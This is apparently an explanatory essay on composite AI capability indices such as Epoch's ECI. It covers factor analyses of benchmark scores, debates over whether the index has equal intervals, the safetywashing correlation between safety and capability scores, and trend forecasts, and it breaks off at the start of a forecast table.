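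Kearns analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 BBH subtasks with and without the log-odds conversion. With raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. A second accounted for 16% and loaded most strongly on some of the harder subtasks, so it looks like a difficulty factor. With scores corrected for chance and converted to log-odds, three sizeable factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. In a closely related analysis that also included model size, the third factor loaded on much the same hard subtasks as the second had with raw scores. Curvature therefore probably doesn't fully explain the hard-subtask factor, though it may have exaggerated the dominance of the first factor.

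Log-odds, however, magnify noise near the guessing rate. On a two-option subtask with 250 questions, a rise from 51% to 54% is about one standard error, but in log-odds corrected for chance it counts as much as a rise from 54% to 64%. Scores below chance have no log-odds after this correction. Some of the extra dimensions in the converted data could come from weak models' lucky and unlucky guesses.

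### Findings from 2023 to 2026

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply factor analysis to language models, using 29 models from Stanford's HELM. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The language-modelling factor loaded mainly on tests that measure how well a model predicts text, in bits per byte, so it may partly reflect that shared metric. The fit was poor by the usual standards, as the team had expected with such a small sample.

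Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started from abilities that psychologists distinguish in humans, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. According to Kearns, they couldn't get an acceptable fit with those abilities as separate factors, but a general factor plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading did fit. In the same year, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used three principal components of seven benchmark scores to extrapolate how stronger models would do on more complex tasks.

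More recent samples include stronger models. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single factor in results from Artificial Analysis. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 leading models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23% of the table of models and benchmarks. When they hid some of these scores, two dimensions predicted them better than one or three did. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applied PCA to the data behind the ECI.

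| | Models | Benchmarks | Share of the largest dimension | Dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | HELM tasks | 33% of shared variance | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% of all variance | 2 |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | about 80% of all variance | 3 |
| Kearns, raw scores | 4,395 | 19 subtasks | 72% of shared variance | 5 |
| Kearns, log-odds | 4,395 | 19 subtasks | 41% of shared variance | 5 |
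| Epoch AI | those with 8 or more scores | those from 2023 or later | about half of all variance | 1 or 2 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% of all variance | 1 |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 6 to 42 | 4 to 13 | 78% to 90% of all variance | 2 |

The last row comes from small subsets of the table that have no gaps, because PCA needs complete data. One subset has 10 benchmarks but only 7 models. Seven models can produce at most six components, so the largest two would explain at least a third of the variance even in pure noise. The tests on hidden scores are better evidence. The final predictor, BenchPress, had a median error of 4.6 percentage points. It stores each model's average level and two corrections, so in effect it describes each model with three numbers.

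A narrow set of tests can look even more one-dimensional. In the audit *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, one component explained 95% of the variance across 23 cybersecurity tasks, though the analysis included only 10 models.

### Claudiness and the ECI's residuals

Epoch AI's first component has positive weights on all the benchmarks listed, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, so it resembles a general capability score. The second component is borderline significant in a parallel analysis. Its largest weights are:

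| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | using a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | using a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | understanding videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | predicting motion from images | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research mathematics | −0.26 |

The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI, so Epoch named it "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are strong at acting as agents and weak at vision and advanced mathematics for their level of general capability.

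The ECI's prediction errors show a similar pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude models did better than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a photo-location test, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different skills. The pattern doesn't independently confirm Claudiness, because both analyses use essentially the same data.

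Epoch also had to fill in missing scores before running PCA. It estimated each one from the five most similar models, which are sometimes from the same developer. Filling in scores this way could strengthen any resemblance among Claude models that was already in the data.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a related pattern in their larger collection. Four of the top five models on their second dimension are Claude models, and competition mathematics is again at the opposite end. But agentic search is also at the mathematics end, whereas Epoch's component puts agentic tasks on Claude's side. The dimension may partly separate old tests from new ones, because several benchmarks at the mathematics end date from 2026 and the coding benchmarks at the other end are mostly older. The first dimension is more robust. In the reported scores alone, 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with it.

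### Humans and models on four axes

A single axis fails more clearly once the data include people. Most people solve nearly all the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI but score near chance on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, and many AI models show the opposite pattern. In the ECI's formula, the expected score rises with capability on every benchmark. A model with a higher expected score than a person on GPQA must therefore also have a higher expected score on ARC-AGI, so no choice of difficulties and slopes can reproduce both results.

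The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's four-axis version of the ECI, from September 2026, gives each test-taker $m$ four abilities $\theta_{mk}$. Each benchmark $b$ has a positive loading $a_{bk}$ on each ability, a difficulty $d_b$ and a guessing floor $c_b$:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=c_b+(1-c_b)\,\sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{4}a_{bk}\theta_{mk}-d_b\Big)$$

A strong ability can make up for a weak one inside the sum. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the fit didn't settle on any solution. It named the four axes after the benchmarks that depend almost entirely on one of them:

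| Axis | Typical benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, chemistry and biology questions |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index |
| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ |

The legacy axis may reflect when testers used the benchmarks more than it reflects a distinct ability. The eight benchmarks that define it most purely have no results for models released after mid-2024, so recent models' positions on it rest on assumptions.

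The average test-taker has only about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Without more assumptions, repeated runs produced different axes. The lab therefore assumed that expert humans are at least as good as less skilled ones on every axis, and that each new release in a model family is likely to improve on the last. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same axes.

Even so, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or small models differently than the other six did, mainly on the agentic axis. Both solutions describe the scores equally well. The best models have probably passed average humans in fluid intelligence in the majority solution, but not in the other. Determining which is right would require more human test results or further assumptions.

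The four-axis fit predicted left-out scores much better than a one-axis fit to the same data. These data include humans, so the improvement doesn't show that four axes are needed to describe the scores of AI models alone.

### Explanations of a strong first factor

Epoch AI contrasts two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Epoch considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data somewhat stronger evidence.

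Model size could partly explain why benchmark scores correlate. When Kearns removed the effect of parameter count from the BBH scores, the average rank correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 62% to 49%. Much of the common variation remained, but parameter count ignores the amount and quality of training data. Krakauer notes that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which could make their scores rise together without any common mechanism. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks with results spanning many years show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

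The psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that a general factor can arise without any general ability. Suppose there are $N$ independent skills, all equally important, and benchmark $i$ draws on a random share $q_i$ of them. Two benchmarks then have about $Nq_iq_j$ skills in common, and their expected correlation is

$$r_{ij}=\frac{Nq_iq_j}{\sqrt{Nq_i}\sqrt{Nq_j}}=\sqrt{q_i}\,\sqrt{q_j}$$

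If each benchmark used a random 730 of 1,000 skills, any two would correlate at about 0.73, the median that Epoch found. A single factor with loadings of $\sqrt{q_i}$, where $q_i$ is the share of skills that benchmark $i$ uses, would produce the same correlations. A good fit of a one-factor model therefore can't show that AI models have one ability. Later theories in psychology add that skills may also strengthen one another as they develop.

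The number of dimensions also depends on which models are in the sample. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) compared full leaderboards with the top half of models by average score. The last column below shows what selection alone would do if models had one normally distributed general ability, plus a separate ability for each benchmark. Keeping the top half would remove 64% of the variance in general ability but none in the separate abilities, so the correlations between benchmarks would fall.

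| | Effective dimensions, all models | Top half | Top half, expected from selection alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard, 6 benchmarks | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Both versions combined, 12 benchmarks | 2.1 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| LiveBench, 7 benchmarks | 2.6 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

The match is close enough that the higher numbers could arise even if leading models have the same structure of abilities as other models. But the higher numbers do mean that a general index separates leading models less reliably than it separates strong models from weak ones. In Epoch's data on 49 models and 31 benchmarks, the number of dimensions instead fell from 7.1 for all models to 5.7 for the top half, but the top half has only about 25 models, which is too few to estimate that many dimensions well.

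Krakauer found that the first component of four benchmarks explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer connects this drop with the arrival of reasoning models. But the two groups contain only eight and four models, and a narrower range of ability in the later group would also have lowered the share.

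Selecting a subset of models can even reverse the correlation between two benchmarks. Sha and Zhao report that scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, correlate at about 0.50 across 4,576 models but at −0.64 in a subset of 188. If two benchmarks correlate at $r$, any positively weighted sum of their scores correlates with at least one of them at no more than $\sqrt{(1+r)/2}$. This limit is 0.87 for all the models and 0.42 for the subset, so within the subset an index of the two tests would be a poor guide to at least one of them.

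Experiments could separate these explanations better than more correlations could. If training a model only on coding also raised its scores in unrelated subjects, that would support the deep reading. Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that they haven't trained for. Haznitrama and colleagues offer a small example, a puzzle test in which models complete a pattern of images. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, but a correlation of 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2 among six models.

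### Reflective and formative measurement

Measurement theorists distinguish two relationships between an index and its component scores. In reflective measurement, an underlying quantity causes the scores, as the temperature of a room affects the reading on every thermometer in it. In formative measurement, the scores define the index, as the prices of bread, rent and fuel define a consumer price index.

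$$\text{reflective: } x_j=\ell_jf+e_j \qquad\qquad \text{formative: } I=\sum_j w_jx_j$$

Ingredients of an index should correlate if they are reflective, but they don't have to if they are formative. Dropping a reflective ingredient only makes the index less precise, while dropping a formative one changes what the index means. A price index, for example, has formative ingredients. Its weights depend on what households spend, not on correlations, so rent belongs in it even if rent moves independently of the price of bread.

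The AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues is formative. It gives long-term memory storage a tenth of the weight, although GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 on it. A PCA of those two models' scores would leave this ability out, because scores that don't vary can't correlate with anything. The ECI is reflective in form, since its formula treats capability as the source of the scores. But Ho and colleagues suggest that users could give more weight to benchmarks they find more reliable or more relevant to their purpose. Weighting by reliability is compatible with a reflective index, but relevance is a formative reason for weighting.

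An index that links models with no tests in common has to be reflective, at least in the statistical sense, because it uses performance on some benchmarks to infer performance on others. This works whether the correlations come from one ability or from Thomson's overlapping skills, as long as they stay stable. An index for choosing a model for a job should be formative, with weights that reflect the value of each task. An index for judging danger should also be formative, because a specialised skill may matter most when it doesn't follow general capability. Krakauer quotes a description of *g* as something that "summarizes a system without causing it", which suits a formative index.

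### Safety benchmarks and the capability component

Factor models can also test whether a benchmark measures something other than general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) extracted a capability component that explained around 70% of chat models' performance, then measured its correlation with scores on safety benchmarks. Many of these scores correlated strongly with the component, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. It proposes looking for safety improvements beyond what greater capability would bring.

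A high correlation still leaves room for such improvements. If a safety benchmark correlates with capability at 0.8, capability accounts for 64% of its variance. The other 36% includes noise and any real differences in safety between equally capable models. The correlation doesn't show that capability causes safety, because newer models tend to have had both more general training and more safety training. As the paper points out, a low correlation doesn't make a safety benchmark good, since a test that measured only noise would also have one.

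Some safety benchmarks track capability less closely than others. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's 2026 data, the entry labelled "Safety" has a positive weight on the general dimension, but it is one of the five smallest. Adding such a benchmark to a reflective index would hardly change the ranking. In a formative index, it could lower the rank of a capable but unsafe model, and the builder would have to decide how much capability a given gain in safety is worth.

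## Whether equal steps on the index are equal gains

Epoch AI calls the ECI linear, so a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Epoch adds that other things people care about needn't be linear in ECI points. At the index's launch, for example, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. But Epoch interprets a change in the slope of an ECI trend as faster or slower progress, which is justified only if equal steps on the index are equal gains.

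### Lewis's argument

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI supports such readings:

1. Claims about the pace of progress compare the sizes of gains, so they need an interval scale of capability.
2. The available measures put models roughly in order of capability, but they don't determine the size of the gaps.
3. Claims about the pace of progress therefore lack support.

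Lewis argues for the second step by saying that a score is two links away from what people care about. A maths test measures how well someone answers its questions, which is only related to being good at maths. These loose links are enough to preserve order, so someone who gets 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but not necessarily 50% better. Similarly, fast footballers tend to be better footballers, but nobody thinks footballing ability is proportional to running speed.

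Lewis argues that the logistic curve alone sets the intervals in the ECI. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and so does a rise from 73% to 88%. Lewis compares this with IQ tests, which traditionally convert ranks to a bell curve, so that the gap between 85 and 100 equals the gap between 130 and 145 by definition.

The first step of the argument is slightly too strong. Saying that AI improved faster this year than last only requires knowing which gain was larger, and people can sometimes judge that without a scale. Lewis's own example is that the difference in how democratic the United States and North Korea are is larger than the difference between Iceland and the United States. People can't reliably make such judgments when the differences are similar in size, and the judgments can't support a claim like "twice as fast".

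One commenter on *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, the EA Forum copy of the essay, wrote that practically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with Lewis. Another reader objected that the ECI's straight line and the exponential growth of time horizons show the same progress in different units. That seems right, but it supports Lewis's argument, because whether progress looks steady or explosive then depends on the units.

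A third commenter pointed out that equal steps are hard to define even for temperature. A gas thermometer and one based on electrical conductivity agree only at the two points where their makers calibrate them to match. Someone could also insist that going from 10 to 100 kelvin is the same step as going from 100 to 1,000. The commenter recommended asking narrower questions instead, such as how likely a model is to solve a problem that takes a skilled person a week.

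A reader of the LessWrong copy of *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argued that the correlations among benchmarks, and between the ECI and time horizons, partly validate the index. Lewis agreed that the correlations support a general sense of "more capable", but said they don't show how much better a model with a given lead in score will perform. Another reader asked whether the shape of the curve matters if every measure is rising fast. Often it doesn't, but it does for anyone who wants to know whether progress is speeding up.

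### The same predictions on an exponential scale

A change of variables shows how little the benchmark scores say about intervals. Replace each model's capability $C$ with $K=e^{C}$ and each benchmark's difficulty $D$ with $\Delta=e^{D}$. The ECI's curve becomes

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}=\frac{K^{a}}{K^{a}+\Delta^{a}}$$

Every model has the same expected score on every benchmark as before, so benchmark results can't be evidence for one version over the other. But if capability rises linearly over time, $C=c_0+rt$, then $K=e^C=e^{c_0}e^{rt}$ grows exponentially.

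The new version isn't contrived, because with a slope of 1 it is $K/(K+\Delta)$, the form the Danish statistician Georg Rasch used when he introduced the model in 1960. *Probability Time Trials*, a text on Rasch's methods, calls this the most intuitive form because it divides the person's odds by the sum of the person's and the question's odds.

The next table shows five imaginary models released a year apart, each 10 ECI points above the last. The exponential scale, $2^{(\text{ECI}-130)/5}$, doubles every 5 points, as time horizons roughly did. The flattening scale, $100\,(1-2^{-(\text{ECI}-130)/10})$, rises toward 100 but never reaches it.

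| Year | ECI | Exponential scale | Flattening scale | Expected score on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 1 | 0 | 23% |
| 2 | 140 | 4 | 50 | 39% |
| 3 | 150 | 16 | 75 | 59% |
| 4 | 160 | 64 | 88 | 76% |
| 5 | 170 | 256 | 94 | 88% |

Progress is steady in the first column of capabilities, very rapid in the second and almost zero in the third. All three scales predict the scores in the last column when each is paired with a matching curve.

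Whether one jump is larger than another also depends on the scale. Ho and colleagues estimated that GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 was perhaps double GPT-4's lead over GPT-3, although many people found the later advance less impressive. The researchers suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that sparse data made the estimates for early models unreliable. The choice of scale could also explain the mismatch. Suppose the three models score 1, 2 and 4, so the second jump is twice the first. Taking base-2 logarithms gives 0, 1 and 2, which makes the jumps equal. Replacing each score $x$ with $-1/x$ gives −1, −0.5 and −0.25, which makes the first jump twice the second.

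Lord (1975), in *The ‘ability’ scale in item characteristic curve theory*, made a similar point about school tests. In six sets of test results, harder questions tended to have steeper curves. Lord considered this pattern unpleasant and removed it by transforming the ability scale. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, gives the transformation for one case. If $\theta$ is the original ability, the new scale is proportional to

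$$-0.27+1.1694\,\theta+0.2252\,\theta^2+0.0286\,\theta^3$$

The four equal steps from −2 to 2 on the θ scale become 0.69, 0.97, 1.42 and 2.05 on the transformed scale, ω, so the last is about three times the first. Lord saw "no firm basis for preferring the θ scale to the ω scale".

The ECI has the same pattern. Lewis found that the slopes of benchmarks released from 2024 onwards are, on average, about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. A transformation like Lord's would stretch the upper part of the scale and make recent progress look faster. Lewis instead suspects that newer benchmarks happen to suit the newer reasoning models and already exaggerate their gains, which would call for the opposite correction. The slopes alone can't show which correction is right, or whether either is needed.

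### Conjoint measurement

The best defence of equal intervals starts from a fact that the rescaling argument leaves out. Ballou points out that test results show more than an order, because they also reveal how ability trades off against difficulty. Suppose we know the exact expected scores of three models on three benchmarks:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 27% | 12% |
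| Model B | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Model C | 88% | 73% | 50% |

A scores the same on the easy benchmark as B does on the medium one, so the step in capability from A to B offsets the step in difficulty from easy to medium. B gets 73% on the easy benchmark and C gets 73% on the medium one, so the step from B to C offsets the same increase in difficulty. In this sense the two steps in capability are equal. This argument uses only matching scores and doesn't require a logistic curve.

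Measurement theorists call this additive conjoint measurement. It requires, among other things, that the data meet two conditions:

- If one benchmark is harder than another for some model, it is harder for every model. Likewise, a model that beats another on one benchmark beats it on all of them.
- If two steps in capability offset the same increase in difficulty, they must also match when measured against any other increase in difficulty. In the table, the step from medium to hard gives the same result as the step from easy to medium.

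When all the conditions hold, one can place models and benchmarks on a common scale so that the order of the scores depends only on the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. Only the scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as on any interval scale.

In *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, Perline, Wright and Wainer present the Rasch model, in which all questions have the same slope, as a special case of this theory. But fitting the model to data doesn't prove that the data meet the conditions. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) accepts this criticism but maintains that a Rasch model could in principle yield conjoint measurement.

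Even perfect data don't determine whether the index should show equal trade-offs as equal differences or as equal ratios. If models A, B and C score 0, 1 and 2 on one scale, exponentiating those scores gives about 1, 2.7 and 7.4. The equal differences become equal ratios, and no information is lost.

Ballou gives an example where this choice matters. A firm rotates thirty workers among thirty machines and records the output of each pair. A measurement theorist finds that the data fit the conjoint conditions and derives a productivity scale for the workers. An engineer then times the work and finds that output is the share of time the worker pays attention multiplied by the share of time the machine runs. The theorist's scale is the logarithm of the engineer's. If three workers pay attention 25%, 50% and 100% of the time, they are equally spaced on the theorist's scale, but on the engineer's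 scale the second gap is twice the first. Each scale has equal intervals, but they measure different properties, so the firm has to decide which property it cares about.

### Free slopes

The ECI doesn't meet the conditions for additive conjoint measurement, because it lets each benchmark have its own slope. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, but ARC-AGI is harder than WeirdML for a model at ECI 140 and easier for one at ECI 150. Benchmarks with different slopes therefore have no single order of difficulty. The effect of a step in capability also depends on the benchmark. Ten ECI points add 0.8 to the log-odds on WeirdML and 2.1 on ARC-AGI, whereas in a Rasch model they would add the same amount on every benchmark.

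Ballou argues that models with unequal slopes can also produce an interval scale, though some advocates of the Rasch model conclude that they can't. Polynomial conjoint measurement, a more general theory, allows a third factor that multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty, as the slope does. In effect, each group of questions with the same slope gives its own scale of the test-takers, and these scales may differ only in their zero point and unit.

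This justifies the ECI's formula in principle, but there is too little data to check whether the conditions hold. The index has 59 benchmarks, each with its own estimated slope, and most models have been tested on only a few of them. The conditions also concern exact expected scores, while the 2025 fit was typically off by about 10 percentage points. Ballou makes the same complaint about school tests, where each pupil answers too few questions for violations of the conditions to be noticeable.

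The formula also assumes that all benchmarks have the same curve, apart from shifting and stretching. For a single benchmark, any rising curve will do, because it only defines the scale. The assumption that the other 58 curves have the same shape on that scale is a factual one and could be false. Lewis notes that without this assumption, one is left with something like Mokken scaling, which assumes only that scores rise with capability and yields only an order.

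Benchmark builders could select tasks until all slopes matched, as makers of Rasch-based school tests do. Ballou warns that the data would then represent only a selected part of reality. Lewis adds that such an index would measure the odds of answering those particular questions, so it may precisely measure something other than general capability.

### Replacing the logistic curve

Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0 and 1 fits their data about as well as the S-curve. The two also predicted scores left out of the fit about equally well. The S-curve did better on the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better, with −6,490 against −6,472.

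The paper compares only how well the two curves fit, not the capabilities estimated from them. Changing the curve's shape, unlike the exponential rescaling, changes the predicted scores, so it could change the order of closely matched models. The next table shows how many units of capability a gain on one benchmark represents under three curves that are equally steep at 50%. The normal curve is the cumulative bell curve.

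| Gain in score | S-curve | Normal curve | Clipped line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 73% to 88% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 88% to 95% | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| 95% to 98% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.12 |

Fitting the benchmarks jointly reduces the differences, because a model that scores near the top of one benchmark usually scores in the middle range of another. The differences matter most for the leading models, which have the fewest unsaturated benchmarks.

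More data could help choose a curve. According to Lewis, chess ratings moved from the normal curve to the logistic one because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. AI benchmark scores are too noisy near 0% and 100% for a similar test.

Lewis considers the choice of curve a relatively minor problem, since ECI values have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' ranks on the same index. But that correlation is weak evidence that the intervals between scores are robust. The squares of the numbers from 1 to 10 also have a correlation of 0.97 with their ranks, although the gap between the last two squares, 81 and 100, is more than six times the gap between the first two, 1 and 4.

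### Simple relations with other quantities

Physicists didn't settle on a temperature scale by checking equal steps directly. They kept the scale on which the laws of heat took a simple form. The ECI has a defence of this kind. Ho and colleagues found that estimated capability is roughly linear in the logarithm of the time horizon and in the logarithm of training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. For time horizons, the relation is

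$$\text{time horizon}=e^{\,3.69\,C-4.58}$$

Its R squared of 0.85, mentioned earlier, compares with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data.

Steps on the index can be expressed in terms of compute. In three families of Meta's Llama models, each built with one training recipe, capability rose by an average of 0.168 units whenever the natural logarithm of compute rose by 1. Ten ECI points equal 0.42 units on the paper's scale, so a 10-point gain takes about 12 times as much compute. The estimate ranges from 8 to 33 times across the individual families. If "equally impressive" means "requires the same multiplication of compute", the ECI's linearity is a testable claim with some support. Each step still requires far more compute in absolute terms than the one before.

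But these relations are just as simple on the exponential scale, where the time horizon is proportional to a power of capability, and capability to a power of compute. Together, the two estimates imply that the time horizon grows as compute to the power 0.62 for a fixed recipe, whichever scale is used. Simplicity is therefore a reason to rule out strange scales, but not to choose between the ECI and its exponential.

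The ECI is perhaps the more intuitive scale. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. Lewis observes that if capability were proportional to the time horizon, that one update would be a larger advance than everything from zero to Opus 4.5. Lewis also suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty relative to their ability, which would make the logarithm of the time horizon the more natural measure.

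These considerations weaken the second step of Lewis's argument, since they give some reason to prefer certain intervals to others. Lewis concedes that capability is closer to linear in the ECI than in the ECI raised to the power 250, but replies that trends and growth rates need a scale that is almost exactly right, and that beating an absurd alternative doesn't show the ECI is that accurate. That seems fair for precise claims such as "twice the jump", though rougher claims may not need such an exact scale.

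### Which statements survive a rescaling

A statement about an index is safe from the rescaling argument if it stays true under every transformation that preserves the models' order.

| Statement | Survives every such rescaling? |
|---|---|
| Model A is more capable than model B | yes |
| One developer's best model overtook another's in June | yes |
| Open-weight models reached GPT-5's level a certain number of months after GPT-5 | yes |
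| Reaching a given level now takes a sixth of the compute it took a year ago | yes |
| The jump from A to B was twice the jump from B to C | no |
| Progress was faster this year than last | no |
| Capability is growing linearly, or exponentially | no |
| The gap between two developers has halved | no |

Rescaling the index does not change the lag between models, because a lag compares the dates at which models reach the same level, and equal levels stay equal on any scale. A gap in months is therefore safer to report than a gap in index points.

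Changing the scale can change which of two averages is higher, as the wine grades in the first section showed. This can affect even the order of single models, because the Bayesian ECI reports an average over many plausible values for each model. If model A is certainly at 160 and model B is equally likely to be at 155 or 164, A leads by 160 to 159.5. On the exponential scale from the earlier table, B leads by 72 to 64. The probability that A is more capable than B is 50% on both scales, so for close pairs it is better to publish that probability than the difference in averages.

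A claim that progress is accelerating can still hold after a limited amount of rescaling. If an index rises by 7 points in one year and 14 in the next, the second gain is still larger on a new scale as long as the second year's points are, on average, more than half the size of the first year's. In Lord's transformation, neighbouring steps differ by a factor of 1.4 to 1.5, and the first and last by a factor of 3. A doubling of pace between neighbouring parts of the scale would still be an acceleration after that much distortion in either direction, but a doubling between the two ends might not. Anyone who reports an acceleration could also state how much distortion would erase it.

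*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post that Lewis builds on, recommends avoiding the scale where possible. It suggests comparing sample outputs side by side to show how much models have improved, and tracking specific milestones directly instead of merging them into one number.

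## Using an index for forecasts

An index can track progress for longer than a single benchmark because it remains usable after individual tests saturate. The simplest way to forecast is to draw a straight line through the best models' past index values and extend it. This assumes that progress is linear on the index's scale and will continue at its past pace. However, equal steps on the scale may not be equal gains in capability.

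### A straight line through the best models

Ho and colleagues fitted their line only to models that had the highest estimated capability of any model at their release. They used least squares to find the $a$ and $b$ that bring the line $C=a+bt$ closest to the estimated capabilities, where $t$ is the release date in years. The slope $b$ was 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. This is about 13 ECI points a year (11 to 16), or roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, which is a little over four months of progress.

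The slope hardly depended on which benchmarks were in the fit. When the researchers dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the median slope was 0.54, and 95% were between 0.43 and 0.64. The starting date mattered more. Adding the sparse data from before 2023, which the main analysis leaves out, lowered the slope to 0.42.

The confidence interval assumes that the same line continues, so it doesn't cover a change in what drives progress. Ho and colleagues tested a forecast across such a change by fitting a line to the models available at the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models. The line slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

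Using only record holders also tends to select models whose capability is overestimated, as happens with the top ratings in Chatbot Arena.

### Detecting a change of pace

To look for an acceleration, a forecaster can replace the single line with two pieces that meet at a breakpoint $\tau$:

$$C(t)=a+bt+c\,\max(0,\,t-\tau)$$

The slope is $b$ before the breakpoint and $b+c$ after it. The breakpoint is also a fitted parameter, and the method reports an acceleration if the ratio $(b+c)/b$ exceeds a threshold.

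In the real data, Ho and colleagues found a breakpoint in April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or from about 8 to 16 ECI points a year. The ratio of 1.95 fell just short of their threshold of 2, but this is hardly evidence against a doubling, because if the pace exactly doubles and the estimation errors are symmetric, the estimated ratio falls below 2 about half the time.

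The team also tested the method on simulated data in which the true pace was known. In one set-up, 600 simulated models appear over ten years, and each takes a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. At some point the models start to improve faster, while the benchmarks keep getting harder at the old pace. The team estimated capabilities from the simulated scores, fitted the two-piece line to the record holders and measured how long the method took to detect the change.

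With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months if all models accelerated. Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

The method also raised many false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. If a real acceleration occurred in one of every ten periods and the method always detected it, only 23% of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

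Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, from a single line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fits each curve to the earliest data, measures the curve's error on later releases, then adds one more observation and repeats. It judges the curves mainly by their typical error over the six months after each fit. For forecasters, this is a better test than fit to past data, because a flexible curve can follow old data closely and still predict badly.

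Epoch applied the test to the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML V2. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two lines described each of them best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a sudden jump between the lines and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the data don't determine how fast growth will be in later years.

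The jump may explain why Ho and colleagues found a breakpoint in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. The two pieces of their fit have to meet, so it can only represent a sudden jump by starting the steeper piece earlier. The two lines that Epoch later fitted to the ECI cross in February 2024 if extended backwards.

### Epoch's trend and Claude Fable 5.2

In an analysis of ECI values from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year since September 2024. The best non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. The first trend is based on 13 record-holding models and the second on 10.

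Epoch also published a 90% prediction interval for the next record holder. To calculate it, Epoch refitted the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and added the usual scatter of models around the line. The interval is therefore wider than one that covers only uncertainty about the slope. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had an ECI of 174 in November 2026, which can be compared with this forecast:

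| Date | Best model | Its ECI | Trend | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
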